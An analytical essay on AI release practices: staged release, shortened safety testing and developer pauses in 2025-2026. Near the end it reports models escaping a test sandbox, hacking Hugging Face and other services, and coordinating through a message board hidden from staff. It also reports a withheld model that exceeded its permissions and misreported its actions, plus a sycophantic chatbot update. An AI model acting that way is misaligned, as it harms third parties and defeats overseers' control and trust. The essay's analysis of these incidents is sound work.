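The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different objection in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. He pointed out that OpenAI's argument supports releasing a system, waiting until society has adapted and researchers have learned what they can from it, and only then releasing the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months, although nobody thought society had adapted to any of them.

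Trager's condition and Alexander's are hard to meet together. A developer can make each step smaller by releasing more often, but then it has less time to learn between steps. If a serious problem takes three months to find and understand, and new versions come out monthly, two more versions will be in use before anyone has learned from the first. Releasing less often leaves more time to learn but makes each step bigger. Steps can be both small and far apart only if capability grows slowly, and few developers who defend iterative deployment have committed to that.

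Alexander also considered why a careful developer might hurry anyway. A developer with a lead over less careful rivals might want to keep that lead and slow down later, when there are dangerous systems to study. Using up the easy improvements now might make later progress depend on computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. And an early scare might prompt governments to act while there was still time.

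Alexander doubted all of this. OpenAI's rivals had comparable language models within months, so its lead hadn't lasted. Safety researchers told Alexander that existing systems already gave them all the work they could handle. The plan would also work only if companies that were racing at the time became responsible when the stakes rose. OpenAI's pause in training and its decision to hold back a model in 2026 weaken that last doubt somewhat, but they came after serious incidents, and the plan was to slow down before one.

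### Failures that allow no second attempt

People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives its author's views and not necessarily those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises this objection about AI systems that might cause human extinction. Scientific uncertainty doesn't justify running an experiment that might kill everyone. A company that builds such a system should have to show that it's safe, rather than leaving critics to prove that it's dangerous.

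The response also questions whether "continuous" progress should reassure OpenAI, since progress can be continuous and still extremely fast. OpenAI itself expects AI to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, beginning within a few years, which would leave little time to learn from each step.

It's also unclear whether mistakes will still do little damage as developers get better at preventing them. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-behaved model by almost every measure, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because the expert leads harder climbs. If serious incidents become half as common but each does five times as much damage, total harm is two and a half times as great.

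Defenders of early release accept limits on what should be released. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and dangers of release were to shift. In 2025 it added that it might give a risky model only to trusted users, or release something the model had developed instead of the model itself. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* states that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to control it, and that studying real systems can help the world decide whether to slow down.

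These replies concede that some systems are too dangerous to release and learn from, so the two sides now disagree mainly about who will recognise such a system in time. Alexander compared OpenAI's promise to an oil company's promise to take climate change seriously once it becomes a threat. A promise to change course is worth more if the company has written down in advance what would trigger the change.

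The defenders' stronger reply is that someone may still build a very powerful system even if weaker ones aren't released, and its developers would be better off with some experience. Suppose such a system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if its developer has never released anything like it. Experience with weaker systems would cut that chance to 5% if the lessons carried over, and would do nothing if they didn't. Suppose also that releasing the weaker systems intensifies competition, which adds two percentage points to the risk either way. Early release then reduces the risk only if the lessons have more than a 40% chance of carrying over.

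Nobody knows the real figure. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times in response to the incidents and saw none of the worst behaviour in the final version, which suggests a high figure. But OpenAI announced in 2023 that its existing methods would not work on superintelligent systems, because they depend on people being able to judge what the AI is doing.

### GPT-2 and staged release

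Staged release is a compromise between holding a system back and giving it to everyone. The developer widens access in steps and decides at each one whether to continue.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, in stages because it worried that people might use the model maliciously. It published a small version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Many researchers thought the caution was overblown or a publicity stunt, and no great harm followed.

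In a 2025 statement, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of outsized caution that made sense only if AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who was closely involved in the release, objected that OpenAI had deployed GPT-2 iteratively all along and shared lessons at each step. Nolan reported that Brundage wrote on X that OpenAI now seemed to want overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back.

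Brundage has the stronger argument. OpenAI couldn't recall the small versions once people had downloaded them, but it could still withhold the next size up, and the stages were meant to establish that release was harmless, as it turned out to be. Releasing weaker versions first always has a limit, though, because people can't learn from a small model what only the large one can do.

### Restricted access to Mythos

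In April 2026, as part of a staged release of its Mythos models, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations for defensive work but not to the public, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Its longer-term plan, quoted by Willison, was to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before offering anything as capable as Mythos more widely.

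Anthropic learned from the restricted stage that security was now limited by how fast flaws could be fixed rather than found, which no laboratory test could have shown. By May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and others who maintain open-source software, and that 75 of these had been patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A public release in April would have given attackers the same ability to find flaws before maintainers could deal with the backlog.

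On June 2 Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public, describing its new safeguards as robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months and may simply have finished testing them that week. But it hadn't published a standard for them to meet, so outsiders couldn't tell what had changed its mind.

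The staged release also left a gap in testing. Partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, which tested the model's abilities but gave them little reason to attack the new classifiers that Fable 5's safety depended on.

Anthropic has never released Mythos to the general public. Organisations can now apply to use it for security or biomedical work, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable's safeguards have become less disruptive with experience. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, and Anthropic says it is as well protected as the previous version.

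Restricting access also keeps out defenders. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will need tools this powerful to defend themselves, but as of June it had given access to about 200. It also expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, so the head start was temporary.

### What each stage can show

The table uses invented numbers of daily uses to show how long a one-in-a-million fault would take to appear.

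| Who has access | Uses a day | Average wait for the fault | What the stage can reveal | What would justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10,000 | 100 days | Reckless actions during real work | Serious incidents that the developer can't explain or prevent |
| Vetted partners | 1 million | 1 day | Effects on other organisations' systems | Partners finding problems faster than anyone can fix them |
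| Part of the public | 10 million | 2.4 hours | Unexpected uses and new jailbreaks | A dangerous bypass with no reliable block |
| Everyone | 100 million | 14 minutes | Dependence, and the effects of many people acting at once | Harm growing faster than the developer can limit it |

If a fault hasn't appeared in $n$ uses during one stage of a release, the developer can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about $3/n$. Thirty thousand uses without the fault are therefore consistent with a rate of one in 10,000, which would mean 10,000 cases a day at 100 million daily uses. If each stage has ten times as many uses as the last, a fault that did not appear in one stage should appear no more than about 30 times in the next. With 1,000 times as many uses, it could appear about 3,000 times.

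This reasoning assumes that each new group of users resembles the last, but the public differs from vetted partners. A company that passes a security check is unlikely to attack a hospital, so a year of good behaviour by such companies is very little evidence of what criminals would do. A developer can partly make up for this by paying people to attack the system at every stage.

The stages also help only if the developer is prepared to stop. Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for current systems, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. A developer with customers waiting and a rival about to release may be tempted to explain away a bad result, which is harder to do if it set its limits before the stage began.

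Even a careful developer will miss some faults until everyone has access, because they come from the number of users rather than any single conversation. One student who relies on a chatbot for essays is a problem for a teacher, but millions may change what a degree is worth. Likewise, one report of a software flaw is helpful, but maintainers were already asking for a slower pace when the reports came from Anthropic's own scans, and hundreds of thousands of organisations may soon have tools that can produce them.

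## Whether AI developers test less because they can fix later

The second premise of the argument about cheap fixes is that they lead makers to test less. For AI developers, the evidence comes mostly from companies' own accounts of particular releases and from what anonymous staff have told journalists. Developers released some models hastily in 2025 and held several back in 2026, but it's hard to tell whether the ease of fixing models affected those decisions.

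### Two releases that went wrong

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update of April 2025, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None named flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The results of its automated tests looked good, as did those of an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users.

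OpenAI had good results, but its testers felt vaguely uneasy about the update. It launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI didn't say that it released the update because it could easily reverse it. That is only weak evidence that reversibility played no part, since a company is unlikely to publicise such a reason, but the reason OpenAI did give is plausible. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then judged the result partly by whether users liked it, so another month of the same tests probably wouldn't have helped.

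The ease of fixing a model later may still have influenced what OpenAI considered reason enough to stop a release. The tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. It also didn't announce the update, because it expected the changes to be subtle. A provider that can change a model overnight will tend to make many small updates, and may check each one less carefully than it would a new model.

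Afterwards OpenAI decided that no launch is really small, and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even if its only evidence was testers' impressions. This suggests that OpenAI didn't think rollback was enough protection, though the promise was also good publicity.

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, went wrong after an even smaller change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that a code update late on July 7, 2025, accidentally restored some old instructions. Grok was instructed to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, according to an xAI statement quoted in Willison (2025). Grok soon began calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled Grok after 16 hours and then removed the old code.

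xAI seems to have released that behaviour by accident, so the ease of fixing it can't have been a reason for accepting it. The company might test changes to Grok's instructions more thoroughly if they were hard to reverse, but an accident like this can't show that it would.

### Shorter testing periods

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a later model. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one person involved in the o3 tests who called the haste "reckless". METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models,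 also said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time", according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests and so needed less time. That could be true, but in the testing-time model, one week of testing leaves as few faults as 26 weeks only if testers find faults 26 times as fast. Automation might speed up testing that much for faults that testers already know how to look for, but it would help much less with finding abilities that nobody has thought of.

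The person who called OpenAI's haste reckless said demand for the technology made the company want to release it sooner. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* points to competition from Google, Meta and xAI. Windows Central also mentions a report that OpenAI sent invitations to a GPT-4o launch party in 2024 before its safety team had run its tests. A company that sets the launch date first will shorten its tests whether or not it can fix the product later.

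City AM reports that some researchers inside OpenAI said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons. A later fix couldn't undo the harm from such a weapon, so a developer that was rationally substituting fixes for tests would keep testing for that risk. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's reduced testing wasn't rational substitution, but it could have been moral hazard or a response to competition.

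### Monitoring in place of tests

In April 2025, OpenAI said it would stop testing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, which could help someone swing an election. It would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models after release (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

OpenAI's decision to stop testing for persuasion before release and rely on monitoring is the closest example in the record of a developer testing less because it can act later, but OpenAI gave a different reason. It said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for the most severe risks, which involve thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A safety researcher from outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that the change seemed reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before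 release. Dropping a test that doesn't work reduces safety very little. But if monitoring catches a propaganda campaign only after an election, stopping the campaign won't change the result.

The change came in a new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI explicitly considers whether a harm can be fixed in this policy, and gives its closest attention to abilities whose harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It also treats releasing a model's weights as a reason for a new review, even if it has already reviewed the model for hosted use.

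The policy also lets OpenAI count some measures it can take after release when deciding whether a model is safe enough. For example, OpenAI can argue that monitoring will stop malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Better monitoring could therefore let it release a model it would otherwise judge unsafe, as theoretical models of risk compensation predict. That may be sensible if the monitoring works. But the policy doesn't show how many tests, if any, have been skipped because of it.

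### Fable 5 and Astra

In 2026 developers took more precautions before several releases, even though they could still change their hosted models overnight. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards against hacking. It also set its classifiers to block many more harmless requests than at any earlier launch. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, called the approach "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

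Anthropic said it accepted the extra blocking so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The preparations therefore reflect both fear of misuse and a wish to sell the model. Government pressure may also have contributed. Anthropic had been working with US officials since April on the approach behind an executive order on AI security, which came out a week before the launch.

Two months later, OpenAI slowed work on its own next model, Astra. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks without human help. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

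On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause was partial, since smaller runs and tests continued.

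OpenAI had already committed to something similar in its framework, which requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The government doesn't seem to have ordered the delay, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

But OpenAI had also just had a serious accident, when its models hacked into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but OpenAI's announcement listed the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. It's unclear whether OpenAI would have slowed down as much if its policy had been the only reason.

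OpenAI had already paused training in August. It stopped training its most capable models again on September 20 after one of them reached the internet from an isolated test environment, according to an AI-generated summary of a Verge article in SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026).

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The concerns included whether the model stayed within the tasks and permissions users had given it, and whether it accurately reported its actions to them.

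OpenAI's decision not to release the model is the best single piece of evidence against the premise that developers test less because they can fix later. OpenAI knew about the faults and could have released the model anyway, intending to retrain it later. No regulator seems to have required it to hold the model back. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the public information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict OpenAI's standard for release was.

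Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would hold back its latest model for six weeks and limit employees' use of it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, without stronger safeguards, the model was more likely to help attackers or take unauthorised actions, such as hacking. Amodei said the classifiers that block misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable models, and that the delay could continue beyond January.

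A classifier is one of the easiest parts of a hosted model to improve after release, so a developer that relied heavily on later fixes would probably have launched first and improved the classifiers afterward. Anthropic may have waited because it no longer expected a later fix to be a minor disruption. It had learned in June that a weakness in its classifiers could take a model offline for almost 19 days.

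Amodei also hoped that Anthropic's example would encourage rivals to adopt similar practices, and he asked for a law that would let a federal body require pauses in training. A company that wants to set an example has a reason to delay even when the direct benefit is small, though its safety concerns may still be sincere.

### Which harms the developers feared

All four cases of caution involved models that could help with hacking or take actions without permission. The two releases that went wrong in 2025 involved what a chatbot said. A later fix is usually enough for flattery, but it can't undo data theft.

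A developer that relied on fixes instead of tests only where fixes work would behave in much this way. The delays are therefore good evidence that cheap fixes haven't made AI developers careless about everything, but they don't rule out that developers take less care over faults they expect to be able to fix.

Other explanations fit the same pattern. Hacking can do far more damage than flattery, so developers would have reason to test for it more thoroughly even if both were equally easy to fix. The cautious decisions also came later, when models were more capable and OpenAI had already had a serious accident. Six cases that made the news aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, especially since the reported cuts to tests for biological weapons don't fit the pattern.

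### Competition without cheap fixes

Competition could explain hasty releases even if fixes were expensive. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested this with 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Games lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

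Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out a player's earnings. A player who chose unsafe development in every round faced the maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows players' expected earnings over nine rounds if both stuck to one approach.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109.4 | 61.2 |
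| Always unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, always playing safe is better than always playing unsafe against a safe rival, but worse against a rival who never plays safe, even at 90%.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns. Among players who had just played safe and were level with their rival, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe as if the rival had played safe. When both had just played safe, the odds of switching rose by about a third for each step a player was behind.

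The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also seemed to disappear or reverse for players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so someone who expected to lose could take the higher payments for unsafe development at no risk, which is closer to moral hazard than to fear of losing.

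Still, players often chose unsafe development although they could not repair a setback, so people in a race may take risks even without cheap fixes. But this was a short online game between strangers, and companies may behave differently because they have lawyers, customers and a reputation to consider.

OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom.

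The clause has a reasonable purpose, since withholding a dangerous ability achieves less once people can get it elsewhere. But it lets the least careful rival determine how far OpenAI's standards can fall. It also covers harms that OpenAI considers immediate or impossible to remedy, so if OpenAI used it, the ease of fixing problems later would be a poor explanation for the lower standards. Anthropic reasoned similarly in February 2026 when it withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable to control. It argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

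Competition and cheap fixes can also reinforce each other. A developer with a rival gains more from releasing early, and a bad release hurts it less if it can fix the problems cheaply, so it might test less only when both conditions hold.

### A test that caused harm

The Hugging Face incident complicates the question because the harm came from a test rather than a release. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could write attacks on software. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way out and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. One of the models was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026). OpenAI staff later said the agents had been working together for months through a message board the company didn't know about.

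Keeping a model from the public doesn't prevent this kind of harm, and more testing could make it more likely. To learn how much damage a model could do, developers test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, as OpenAI's framework calls for. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incident. In later tests that imitated the original conditions, without those safeguards, its GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to get into surrounding systems 56% of the time.

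A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Stopping the test would have taken little time or effort. The staff may have trusted the test environment to contain the models, which would be a form of risk compensation, or they may have misunderstood the alert.

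OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every test in which models could use tools. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had put in place its own required safeguards for internal use. OpenAI's new rules call for staff to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

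### Records that could settle the question

The best evidence would be each developer's own testing records from before and after fixes became easier. The records should list staff hours and computing separately, so that a drop in staff hours due to automation isn't mistaken for less testing. They should also show what each test was meant to find. The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts.

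| Explanation | Tests for faults a fix can undo | Tests for permanent harm | When the change should come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper fixes, harm to others counted | Fall | Stay about the same | After fixes get faster or cheaper |
| Cheaper fixes, harm to others ignored | Fall | Fall | After fixes get faster or cheaper |
| Competition | Fall | Fall | When a rival is about to release |
| Better testing tools | Take less time but catch as much | Take less time but catch as much | After the new tools arrive |

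For example, it took OpenAI about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o safely. Suppose a developer cut that time to one hour, and its testing for bad tone then fell from 400 hours per release to 250, while its testing for hacking fell from 600 to 580. Something that affected all tests, such as a tighter deadline, might explain the drop of about 3% in testing for hacking, but it probably wouldn't explain the 38% drop in testing for tone.

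Researchers could also use lists of the faults each developer knew about at launch, with its estimate of the harm each fault could do. If easier fixes make a company less careful, we would expect it to launch with more known faults that it can repair. Researchers would also need to count the faults that appeared after release and check whether the older, longer tests would have caught them. They could check the minutes of launch meetings to see whether anyone argued for going ahead because the company could always roll the model back.

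It would also be useful to compare hosted and open-weight models from the same developer, since a developer can't recall open-weight models. OpenAI's delay of its open-weight release in 2025 suggests that it might test such models more, but the comparison would have to involve models with similar abilities. The small number of releases is also a problem. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, so even complete records from one company would include only a handful of cases before and after a change.

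Developers don't have to publish most of the evidence that would show whether they test less because they can fix later. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, but the summaries don't have to include testing hours or the arguments made at launch meetings. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models similar to its employees' access. These evaluators would be well placed to collect this evidence if Anthropic also let them see its launch decisions and publish what they found.
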